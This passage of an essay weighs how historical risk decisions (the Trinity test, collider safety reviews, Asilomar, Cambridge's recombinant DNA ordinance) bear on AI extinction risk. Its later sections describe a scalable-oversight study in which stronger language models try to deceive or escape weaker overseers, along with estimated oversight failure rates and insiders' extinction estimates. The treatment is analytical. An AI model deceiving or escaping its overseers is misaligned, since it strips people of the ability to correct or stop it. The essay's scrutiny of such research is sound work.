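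A city that refuses to allow research may only move the danger elsewhere. Ackermann, who had helped bring the laboratory to the council's attention, ended up supporting the research partly for this reason. If scientists could not do it in their laboratories, she said, they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Harvard biologists did go elsewhere, borrowing space at MIT and in New York while they waited for their own laboratory. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took important experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre.

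Whether a city is the right body to decide depends on the kind of harm. A city can reasonably decide about an infection that might spread through its sewers, but it is far too small to decide about an epidemic or the irreversible change that Erwin Chargaff feared. The board's task was to judge the danger to public health in Cambridge. It never claimed to have settled whether anyone should take a risk on behalf of humanity, and nobody had shown that such a risk existed.

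Congress could have decided for the whole country, and members introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. Some scientists and drug companies supported national legislation because they hoped it would override local rules like those in Cambridge. None of the bills passed. Scientists lobbied against them, and new evidence made the research look safer.

### Fifty years later

Historians still disagree about how much the Cambridge episode achieved. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University who organised the 2025 Asilomar meeting, returned to it in "Recombining Representation", a 2026 essay in *Science*. *From recombinant DNA to AI*, Rice University's introduction to the essay, emphasises the board's months of quiet work more than the noisy hearings, and calls the board one of the earliest cases of direct public involvement in governing biotechnology. Campos says in the introduction that people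 weigh the promise and danger of new technologies in familiar ways, even when the technologies are very different.

Leber is more sceptical and thinks Cambridge has become a myth. He draws on Rae Goodell, a communication researcher who pointed out in 1979 that the city had used citizens' committees before, and that this one had less technical expertise than others. She also thought the council had less influence than the press suggested. Harvard was already close to approving the laboratory, the same scientists dominated the debate once it moved to city hall, and both universities ran a publicity campaign that included letters to Vellucci from James Watson and Paul Berg.

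Leber adds that much of the later history relied on interviews and films collected at MIT by Charles Weiner, who wanted to show that science was never separate from politics. Krimsky's history drew on the same collection, and reviewers accused him of bias because he had sat on the board. This is a good reason to be careful with the more heroic versions of the story, but the ordinance did change what scientists could legally do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, complained to MIT that Cambridge prohibited experiments that the NIH allowed.

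Science for the People was disappointed for another reason. Park and Thacher admired the board for showing that ordinary people could judge experts, but regretted that it had not asked who would profit from genetic engineering or what it might do to ecosystems. They doubted other cities could count on such a good board, since Cambridge's had depended on a city manager who happened to choose its members well.

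By the time the P3 laboratory was ready, the NIH had relaxed its guidelines so much that Ptashne could work in an ordinary laboratory.

The ordinance lasted longer. Scientists had warned that local rules would drive research away, but Cambridge now has about 130 companies with permits for biological research, according to Cambridge Day. Scheffler argues that the rules helped, because companies would rather meet strict requirements they could plan around than face an argument they might lose. When the Genetics Institute tried to locate in neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance, about 200 residents turned up to question the company and the city would not issue a permit. Biogen's internal papers support this explanation, but they also show that its American advisers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT regardless of the rules. Companies considered Cambridge because of its universities,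 and the ordinance probably made it easier to choose.

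## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a precedent can justify

The Cambridge decision is the only one described so far that ended with a vote by the elected representatives of the people nearest the danger. It also differs from the others in who checked the science.

| | Trinity | Brookhaven | LHC | Asilomar | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Leaders of the bomb project | Laboratory director and US government | CERN and its member states | About 150 invited scientists | City council |
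| Probability stated | None calculated; "three in a million" attributed to Compton | Bounds from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ over ten years | None published | None | None |
| Kind of evidence | Theory | Theory, older accelerators, the Moon and stars | Theory, white dwarfs and neutron stars | Expert judgement, a few tests on bacteria | Testimony from both sides |
| Expected benefit | A plutonium bomb to help end the war | Knowledge of physics | Knowledge of physics | Biology and medicine | Biology and medicine |
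| Independent review | None known | Outside physicists, chosen by the director | Little: four of the five reviewers worked at CERN | Little: mostly biologists judging their own field | Citizens with no stake in the research |
| Public say | None | None | Only through member governments | None | Open hearings and a council vote |

The second row has very little evidence of what chance of disaster society once accepted. Brookhaven is the only case with published calculations, and they gave only bounds. The other figure comes from a remark that a magazine attributed to Compton.

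The public had the most say over the most local danger. A leak in Cambridge would have threatened mainly the city, and the city council voted on whether to allow the work. The accidents feared at Trinity and the colliders would have killed everyone, but the people who ran the work or paid for it made the decision. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the difference may simply be due to the lack of a worldwide equivalent of a city council.

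The expected benefits also differed. The people behind Trinity hoped to save lives within weeks, while the biologists hoped their work would save lives eventually. The collider physicists promised knowledge, and as far as anyone knew, nobody would die if it came a few years later.

In all five cases, nobody knew the chance of extinction to be above zero, and most of the work went ahead. We have no record from the time of anyone setting a tolerable chance of extinction in advance, although Compton later reportedly said that he had set one for Trinity. Experiments that scientists abandon rarely become famous, which partly explains why most of the work in these cases went ahead, so the cases can't show how often people refuse. Even among them, the scientists at Asilomar put off some experiments and Cambridge banned work at the P4 level.

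### A candid secret report and a reassuring public one

LA-602, the 1946 report on igniting the air, was secret, and it ends by acknowledging that its argument is complex, lacks good experimental support and needs more work. The Brookhaven review, by contrast, was public, and its summary calls the quantities relevant to making a black hole "absurdly small". It describes the possible end of the world as "a catastrophic process with profound implications for health and safety", a phrase Kent singles out as an understatement.

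The laboratory's publicity went further. Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* reports that Brookhaven answered the *Sunday Times* with a press release stating that "there is no chance that any phenomenon produced by RHIC will lead to disaster". Brookhaven apparently issued the release before its own panel had reported.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and human extinction, compared the two reports in a June 2008 blog post. According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, he considered LA-602 a genuine discussion of the risks and the Brookhaven review "a work of public relations".

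Yudkowsky objected to how the panel had reached its answer, though he was not afraid of the collider. He quoted a 2002 interview in which Robert Jaffe, the panel's chairman, said that no scientist who understood the physics had ever seen the slightest threat. Yudkowsky argued that if the reviewers already knew the answer, the real analysis had taken about five seconds and the rest was explanation. He partly blamed the public, because a field that admits to any doubt about safety may lose its funding. He concluded that an honest assessment would now have to be written for scientists and kept from the public for fifty years.

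He exaggerated the contrast when he wrote that LA-602 does not begin by asserting a conclusion, because its abstract asserts one. Inside Science quotes its claim that, however hot the air becomes, "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The Brookhaven review also includes doubts, at least in its revised version. Jaffe and colleagues wrote there that the theory of quarks was well established but that "our ability to use it to predict complex phenomena is imperfect", and that theory alone could hardly give an unequivocal bound on vacuum decay. Both reports start with confidence and put the doubts later. They differ most clearly in what they recommend, since LA-602 calls for more research and the Brookhaven panel saw no reason to delay.

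Secrecy may not explain that difference. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that the weapons scientists were free to mention doubts because the military would pay for their work anyway. They also risked little by being candid in August 1946, when the United States had already exploded five atomic bombs.

Another reader objected that a secret assessment cannot help society decide whether to take a risk. Yudkowsky accepted that he had not solved this problem and said only that, other things being equal, a classified analysis was better than none. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Kent could correct the Brookhaven panel's treatment of risk because the laboratory had published it, whereas nobody outside the weapons programme could check LA-602 until the 1970s.

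Yudkowsky was right that scientists whose funding depends on a reassuring answer have a reason to give one. Reviewers independent of the project would be a better remedy than secrecy, because they could admit doubts without losing anything and others could still check their work.

### Three claims in the argument from precedent

People who cite these cases often want to justify some new risk. Their argument has three parts.

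1. People accepted this risk in the past.
2. They were right to accept it.
3. A similar risk is therefore acceptable now.

The first can be true when the second is false. Most countries accepted lead in petrol for decades, and they were wrong to.

In most of these cases, people probably did not accept a risk of extinction, because accepting a risk requires believing there is one. Bethe, Jaffe's panel, and Ellis and colleagues all denied any real danger. The scientists at Asilomar and the review board in Cambridge did knowingly accept a risk, but few of them feared for humanity.

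A later project can rely on an earlier decision only if the reasons that made it right still apply. Similarly, a judge may decline to follow an earlier ruling if the facts are different. The physicists thought Trinity was safe mainly because hot air loses energy faster than fusion can replace it. That reason also covers later bombs exploded in the same air, but it does not help a project whose builders have no comparable argument. Physicists properly reused the safety case for the LHC when they checked whether the evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars would also cover a collider with seven times the energy.

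It is also hard to say what makes two risks similar, because they may have the same probability but differ in every other row of the table. A 1 in a million chance of disaster might be tolerable for a vaccine in a pandemic but not for a firework display.

The argument has another weakness, which is that people can use it again and again. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction is acceptable because somebody took one before, the next project can cite them both. After a thousand such projects, the chance that humanity is still alive would be

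0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A limit for a single project is therefore not enough. Somebody also has to decide how many projects may use it.

### Revealed preference

Risk analysts once tried to make the argument from precedent scientific with a method called revealed preference, which uses the risks people already live with to infer which risks they find acceptable. *A Critique of Cost Benefit Analysis* (Engelmann and Renn) describes the method as comparing benefits and risks "in analogy to historically accepted hazards" and then extending the results to new technologies.

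The engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known attempt, in *Science*, in 1969. He assumed that a society gradually finds a reasonable balance between the dangers and benefits of an activity by trial and error, so that its accident statistics show what balance it wants. For activities such as driving, flying and hunting, he compared the number of deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit in money. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more danger from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. He also found that the acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit:

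acceptable risk ∝ benefit³.

By this rule, doubling the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable.

Other researchers soon questioned the method. In the 1970s, Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* examined whether Starr's numerical relationships were valid, and noted that researchers could also ask people about their preferences. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues did so in 1978, in a study later revisited in *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016). Fischhoff's team asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The members generally thought the risks they were living with were too high to be acceptable.

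Fischhoff and his colleagues objected that past behaviour may not show what people would want if they were well informed and free to choose. Smokers in 1930 did not know what cigarettes would do to them. A miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby. Even people who know the facts and have a choice make mistakes.

All of these problems appear in the cases here. The public in 1945 could not accept a possible danger that nobody had told them about. If the Brookhaven collider posed a risk in 1999, nobody could have avoided it by moving away. The physicists who reviewed the collider knew the subject and were free to object, but they mistook a bound of 1 in 10,000 for a comfortable margin.

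Starr's method has a further problem with extinction, because a society cannot find the right balance by trial and error if the first error kills everyone. Read literally, the statistics would also make every such danger look perfectly safe, since they show no deaths from human extinction until it happens.

A survey of 76 League members is a poor guide to what the world wants, and many people have probably never thought about what chance of extinction they would tolerate. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk.

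Past acceptance of a risk is better evidence if the people concerned understood the danger and could have refused. Cambridge comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its review board studied the question for months and was free to recommend a ban, but it was judging a danger to one city's health.

### Moral luck and the evidence of survival

If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to cite it as a precedent. Trinity is an extreme case of moral luck, the influence of chance on how we judge people. Nagel illustrated moral luck with a drunk driver, whom we blame more if a pedestrian happens to be in his path.

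The philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced the term in 1976, thought that success can sometimes justify a choice that nothing else could. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint. If he becomes a great painter, he may be able to justify what he did, but he cannot know beforehand whether he will become one. Someone might defend risky experiments similarly by pointing to what scientists discovered with the colliders and recombinant DNA.

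The comparison fits extinction poorly, because the painter and his family are still there to judge him if he fails, but no one is left to judge a failed gamble with extinction. Everyone who judges such gambles will therefore have seen them turn out well. The mathematician Richard Hamming recalled that shortly before the Trinity test, a colleague at Los Alamos asked him to check the arithmetic, but not the physics, of a calculation about igniting the atmosphere. When Hamming worried about his part in this, a friend told him that "no one will ever blame you".

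Survival also says little about how large the danger was. Suppose a reckless civilisation takes five gambles, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The chance that it survives all five is

(1 − 1/1,000)⁵ = 0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5%.

With 6 billion people, each of these gambles would involve 6 million expected deaths, so only an extraordinary benefit could justify even one. But the civilisation would almost certainly survive all five, and its people might conclude that taking the gambles had been sensible.

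Now suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that a civilisation is reckless in this way or runs no risk at all. After the civilisation survives five experiments, the probability that it is reckless becomes

0.995 / (0.995 + 1) ≈ 49.9%.

The observer has learned almost nothing. Survival counts for more if the suspected risk is larger.

| Chance of extinction in each gamble | Chance of surviving five |
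|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% |
| 1 in 2 | 3% |

Five successes are good evidence against a 1 in 2 chance of disaster each time, but rejecting a 1 in 1,000 chance with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 successes. The observer-selection effect may further weaken the evidence for people judging their own civilisation.

These gambles are imaginary, and the five cases in the first table are not a record of five real ones. The Cold War is a better example of a real danger. In the foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Martin Rees writes that the superpowers could have "stumbled towards Armageddon through muddle and miscalculation". If he is right, the absence of a nuclear war does not show that they managed the danger well.

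Later research into how a disaster would happen is much better evidence of how risky an experiment was than the fact that people survived it. The success of the Trinity test alone gave physicists no reason to think that the air could never have ignited, but measurements of nitrogen fusion in the 1950s did.

### When a precedent counts against a risk

Trinity can support a strict limit on the risk of ending the world, although people usually cite it to show that responsible scientists have accepted such a risk. If Pearl Buck reported Compton correctly, the largest chance he would accept, even in wartime, was three in a million.

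A project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction would carry more than 300 times the risk that limit allows. If the tolerable risk rises in proportion to the benefit, the project would need a benefit more than 300 times as great as the one Compton expected from the bomb during a world war. Under Starr's cube rule, a benefit seven times as great would be enough. But Starr derived his rule from ordinary accidents, and there is no good reason to extend it to extinction.

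The limit would also be stricter today because there are more people. A chance of three in a million meant about 6,900 expected deaths in 1945. With a little over 8 billion people alive now, the same number of expected deaths corresponds to a chance of less than one in a million.

This argument has the same weaknesses as the one it answers. Past acceptance of a risk does not prove that it was acceptable, and one man's stated limit does not prove that higher risks are unacceptable. Compton may never have given the figure, and if he did, he may have been wrong about what was tolerable. He also told Buck that Nazi slavery would be better than running a chance of ending humanity, which implies a limit of zero.

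The argument is stronger against someone who uses Trinity to defend a larger risk. Compton's interview is the main evidence that anyone in charge of the project weighed a real chance of extinction and accepted it, and in the same interview he gave a limit on the chance he would accept. Anyone who cites the interview to justify a risk has to explain why that limit should not apply to them. Without the interview, Trinity is mainly a case of physicists investigating a danger and concluding that it did not exist, which does not support people who have investigated a danger and could not rule it out.

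## How Trinity, the colliders and recombinant DNA are invoked in arguments about AI

People have already cited Compton's three in a million in the debate about AI, but as an example of careful calculation rather than as a limit on acceptable risk. Others have cited the bomb to warn about arms races or dangers hidden in nature, and recombinant DNA to argue about who should write the rules. The fears that came to nothing are also an obvious source of reassurance.

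### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had worked with Nick Bostrom on how often cosmic disasters strike, urged AI companies to copy the safety calculations that physicists did before Trinity. He was worried that people could lose control of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms them at every kind of thinking, and be unable to correct or stop it when it acts against their interests.

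*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark wrote with three of his students, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. In the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark said that it was not enough for companies to "feel good about it", and that they had to "calculate the percentage". He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules. He said his own calculation had given a probability of 90%.

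The researchers had language models play four games in which a weaker model tries to stop a stronger one from deceiving it or escaping, and used the results to estimate how often a chain of such overseers would fail. With a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, the estimated failure rate ranged from 48% to 91% across the games. It was 90% or just above in two of them, which is probably where Tegmark's figure comes from.

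That 90% figure depends on several choices. It assumes a 400-point rating gap, which in chess means that the weaker player wins about one game in eleven. Nobody knows how large the gap between a superintelligence and its overseers would be, and a larger one would make failure more likely. The researchers also instructed the stronger models to play the adversary, so the 90% is the chance of failing to stop a system that is trying to escape and doesn't account for the chance that it wouldn't try. One of the two games is also a role-play in which a third model decides whether the AI has escaped.

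Engels and colleagues call their games relatively simple and leave estimating the Compton constant to future work in more realistic settings. The Guardian also reported the 90% as the chance that a highly advanced AI would "pose an existential threat", which is not the same as escaping, since people could lose control of a system and survive.

A single figure may not be enough anyway. Suppose that people have to win control afresh at regular intervals, *τ*, and that one failure is permanent. If the Compton constant is *p*, the chance that they are still in control after a time *t* is

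(1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*).

Engels and colleagues suggest working out when this chance falls to a half. Experts disagree enormously about the value of *p*. The paper cites an estimate of 10 to 20% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a negligible one from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, thinks *p* is high enough to make losing control the default outcome. The table assumes one test of control a year.

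| Compton constant | Time until the chance of keeping control falls to a half |
|---|---|
| Three in a million (Compton's reported limit) | about 231,000 years |
| 10% | about 6.6 years |
| 20% | about 3.1 years |
| 90% | the first test |

### What Compton did and did not calculate

As Tegmark says, physicists studied the danger before the Trinity test. He wants AI companies to copy them by calculating the risk as a percentage, but there is no evidence that the physicists ever did this, and Bethe said that Compton had made up his number. Engels and colleagues call the story "apocryphal", but in the next sentence they write that the estimate made Compton support the test.

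The quoted probability has also changed in the retelling. Engels and colleagues give 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the figure that Pearl Buck very probably printed, and The Guardian repeats the figure of one in three million. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* describes the feared event as a nuclear bomb "detonating in atmosphere", but the Trinity bomb was meant to do that, and the fear was that it would ignite the atmosphere.

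Brookhaven would be a better historical model than Trinity for Tegmark's proposal, because physicists there published numbers before the collider ran. It is also less reassuring, because the reviewers misread their own bounds until Kent corrected them. AI companies that calculate their own Compton constants will, like the laboratory, be judging the safety of something they want to switch on. Having several companies do the calculation helps only a little, because they all have this conflict of interest.

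In his reported remarks, Tegmark also does not say what figure would be low enough. Engels and colleagues mention American safety limits for other technologies, such as a chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, but do not propose one for AI. Compton did name a limit, if Buck quoted him correctly.

I think the request is reasonable even without the history. A company that expects to build an AI more capable than its staff should be able to explain how likely it is to lose control of that AI, and why. But a percentage would be only as good as the argument behind it, and Trinity provides no example of a good argument that produced one.

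### Alex Zhao and the arms race

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Fortune, 2026).

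*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces 70 comments online. In one, Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote that American companies could probably coordinate with each other, but he was much more worried about an arms race with China. He wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and ran the test anyway. He feared that countries competing over AI would likewise take "terribly excessive safety risks", which might end in humanity's disempowerment.

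In August a writer on the forum LessWrong went through the physics and replied that the Trinity physicists had raised the danger but ruled it out before the test, so they did not go ahead unsure whether everyone would die. The writer expressed no view on whether anyone should restrict AI.

The reply is right on the main point. Zhao also names the wrong gas, since the physicists worried about nitrogen fusing, not oxygen burning. But the reply makes the case look more settled than it was in July 1945, because it takes its physics from LA-602, a 1946 report.

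The timing also weakens Zhao's argument, because Germany had surrendered before the test and there was no longer a rival to beat to the bomb. The race mattered more in 1942, before Compton and Oppenheimer had a firm answer about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but they agreed only to more research at that stage, and the research itself could not have ignited it. The fallout from Trinity would have supported Zhao's point better, because people under pressure did impose that known danger on others.

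Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarised Zhao's comment without mentioning the possibility of igniting the atmosphere. In its summary, he compares AI to the Manhattan Project and warns that the fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that anyone at Los Alamos believed the test might end the world.

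Another signatory from OpenAI, Leo Gao, drew on the bomb's physics instead of its history. He expected AI's ability to build better AI to reach a critical point, "just like a runaway nuclear chain reaction". In a bomb, each splitting nucleus causes more than one other to split, so the reaction grows. The comparison makes Gao's fear clear, but it is not evidence that AI research will behave this way. Physicists once feared a runaway reaction in the air too, but found that it could not sustain itself. Anyone using Gao's comparison therefore has to show that AI research would sustain itself as the reaction in plutonium does.

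### Nielsen on Castle Bravo

The physicist Michael Nielsen begins *Which Future?* (2026), the text of a talk he gave in January, with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that did go wrong. He blames its unexpected power on lithium-7, and describes the designers as outstanding scientists who missed "a deadly possibility latent in nature". He then mentions the study of atmospheric ignition, and is glad that the mistake was about lithium rather than nitrogen.

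Nielsen focuses more on discovery than on races. He argues that the more deeply people understand the world, the more ways they find to help and to destroy, and that they cannot have one without the other. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and underpinned nuclear weapons. He fears that there may be "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity, and that a superintelligence would find such things ten or a hundred times faster than people have. Defences would not speed up as much, because many depend on whole societies changing how they do things.

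He therefore thinks AI companies concentrate too much on making their own systems behave. He compares this to making matches safe instead of fireproofing buildings. He sees loss of control as a special case of a wider risk that too much destructive power will become too easy to obtain.

Nielsen is fair to include the nitrogen calculation, since telling only the story of Bravo would make physicists look worse at such predictions than they were. But he gives the standard account of Bravo, which Bates and Chadwick's work has put in doubt. If they are right, the designers may have made a mistake in their model rather than overlooked a reaction. That would make Bravo a weaker example of Nielsen's main worry, a new power that nobody knew was there. Fission would be a better example, because hardly anyone before 1938 expected that a heavy nucleus could be split, and by 1945 fission bombs had destroyed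 two cities.

Two of Nielsen's heroes also come from the history of nuclear weapons, and they disagreed. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once there was no German bomb to race against, and later helped to found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear dangers. John Wheeler, whose brother was killed in Italy in 1944, regretted only that the atomic bomb had not come sooner. Nielsen sides with Rotblat but admits he is not certain. Wheeler's regret is a reminder that delay can also lead to deaths, and people who want AI to cure diseases quickly could make a similar argument.

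### The argument from false alarms

The same history can be used to play down the danger of AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a general version of this argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that important new technologies, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off panics that they would ruin society, and that AI had now set off another. He acknowledged that a panic does not rule out real cause for concern.

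The argument is stronger if it uses the cases here instead of Andreessen's, because experts could describe how these disasters would happen. Electric lighting alarmed the public, but Edward Teller raised the question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and Paul Berg led the call to halt experiments with recombinant DNA. Physicists could also describe how a strangelet or a black hole might consume the Earth. None of these disasters happened, and later research made all four fears look weaker. Caution also had a drawback, since Berg came to regret that regulators were still treating engineered crops more strictly than conventional ones. Because the experts' worst fears did not come true in any of these cases, one could argue that the fears of AI experts won't either.

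The historical claim is correct as far as it goes, but four cases are very few. If half of all such warnings were true, the chance of four false alarms in a row would still be

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%.

These cases are also not a fair sample, because a list of famous fears that came to nothing leaves out the fears that came true. Nielsen's list includes asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He says the people who objected to these got little attention at the time because the benefits looked so large. Ullas Gargi of Meta, another signatory of the July letter, cited the ozone treaty as his model for AI.

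Trinity alone shows the problem with picking examples. Scientists there worried about igniting the atmosphere, a groundless fear, and about radioactive fallout, a real danger to the public.

Researchers settled the earlier fears by studying each danger directly. For example, they looked for white dwarfs that would have been destroyed if the feared black holes were dangerous. They relied little on the fact that other fears had been groundless. Showing that the fear of AI is another false alarm would need similarly direct evidence about AI. LeCun's estimate that the risk is negligible would need such evidence too, regardless of what happened at CERN.

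### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded, brought AI researchers and others to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. It published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. The principles include cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict controls on AI systems that could improve themselves.

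The 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA and the 2017 meeting on AI were both held at Asilomar, but they produced very different results. The biologists set specific precautions for each kind of experiment, and federally funded laboratories had to follow them almost at once. The AI principles were broad aims that postponed no experiments, and no funding agency was prepared to enforce them.

"Pacing the Frontier" is closer to the Berg letter of 1974, because people doing the research asked for help restraining it. But Berg and his colleagues asked for an immediate pause, which scientists observed without any law, while the 2026 signatories asked for the ability to slow down later. Dawn Song of Meta wrote that "we may never need it", and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that careless pacing could do more harm than good. Gao said they had turned to a government because no one was willing to stop alone.

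### Gorman's case for a citizens' board

Michael John Gorman, the director of the MIT Museum, prefers the example of Cambridge. He made his case in July in Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). According to MIT STS's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026), the article draws on a symposium the museum held in June with the historians Robin Scheffler and Luis Campos, alongside a theatrical restaging of the 1976 hearings.

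Gorman complains that people discuss AI as though the only choices were reckless acceleration and fearful prohibition. Cambridge, he writes in a passage quoted by MIT News, found a third path, and "it runs through the public rather than around it". The city gave the question to residents who would live with the consequences, and the research went on under safeguards. He argues that people come to trust a technology when ordinary citizens have helped write its rules. He also argues that biotechnology companies settled in Cambridge "precisely because the ground rules were known".

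Most of this matches the record, although Gorman's list of board members includes "a public health nurse, a nun", who seem to have been the same woman. He also oversimplifies the episode. Prohibition was a small part of the Cambridge solution, since the council imposed a moratorium and banned P4 experiments. The claim about business is too strong, since Biogen's advisers, for example, wanted to be near Harvard and MIT whatever the rules were. Leber doubts that the board had as much influence as people now believe, and would probably say that Gorman's article adds to the myth.

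Campos draws a more modest connection between the recombinant DNA dispute and AI. He told Rice University that "people might have AI going through their heads" when they hear the story today, but he did not claim that Cambridge's handling of the dispute shows how to govern AI.

Gorman's proposal has the advantage over Tegmark's of giving the question to people who do not build the technology. But Harvard and MIT had to take the Cambridge board's questions seriously because the city council behind it could close a laboratory. A citizens' panel on AI would need similar power behind it before companies had to do the same.

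## Whether the precedents license or condemn comparable risks from AI

Gorman's proposal is about who should decide. How cautious they should be depends on the size of the danger, and some people who build AI have given estimates of it far higher than any the scientists in the earlier cases are known to have held.

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human values, shared his concern. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Some retellings have shortened that period from ten years to about four. The newspaper's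 own summary says "this decade", and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) says 2030.

### Opinions about the chance of catastrophe

Several other insiders have given figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of them. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. The latest evidence on researchers in general is a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises in Hungarian. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the views of a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI programs make the forecasts.

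| Who | Event | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | over 10% | within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | at least 10% | no date reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | about 50% | no date reported |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI, as reported | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | within three years |
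| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 10% | no date |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 1%, 5%, 10% | 2030, 2050, 2100 |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.08%, 1%, 2% | 2030, 2050, 2100 |
| AI forecasting programs | AI kills about a billion people | under 0.5%, under 5% | 2030, 2050 |

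None of these opinions comes from a calculation like the one physicists did for the atmosphere, and they describe different events. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than 7 billion people alive, and people could lose control of their future permanently without dying.

Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton recently called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Yann LeCun thinks the risk is negligible. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors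 put the chance at 60 to 80%, that others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and that a third group thought too little was known for any estimate.

The samples have problems too. AI Impacts wrote to almost 20,000 addresses and about 10% answered. It thinks researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and admits its interviewees are not representative. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how an earlier AI Impacts survey framed the extinction question.

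Answers to the 2023 survey also varied widely around the median, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating published opinions, and counting their answers as extra evidence would count those opinions twice.

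### Ten per cent and three in a million

A 10% chance is about 33,000 times the figure that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton:

0.1 / 0.000003 ≈ 33,000.

Compton's figure had no calculation behind it, and physics appears to rule out the event it described, so the figure can't show that AI is 33,000 times as dangerous as the Trinity test. If the true chance of that event was zero, the ratio between the two dangers is undefined.

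The division compares two people's attitudes to risk. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped if the risk had been above three in a million. Hubinger believes the danger is over 10%, and he still works at a company that builds the technology. Someone who shares Hubinger's belief can't defend the work by saying that Compton accepted a risk too.

Doubting the 10% figure doesn't close the gap as quickly as one might expect. Suppose a reader thinks there is only 1 chance in 1,000 that Hubinger's estimate is right, and that otherwise the danger is zero. The reader's own estimate should then be

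0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000, which is still 33 times Compton's reported limit. With a little over 8 billion people alive, it comes to more than 800,000 expected deaths.

This reasoning is easy to abuse. By the same reasoning, Horace Dudley's 1975 warning about the atmosphere would have looked serious if readers had given it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. They had good reason to give it a far lower chance, because physicists had measured the reaction he feared. A sceptic about AI needs a comparable reason, not just a sense that the scenario is strange, to put the chance below 1 in 1,000.

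### False alarms and a small real one
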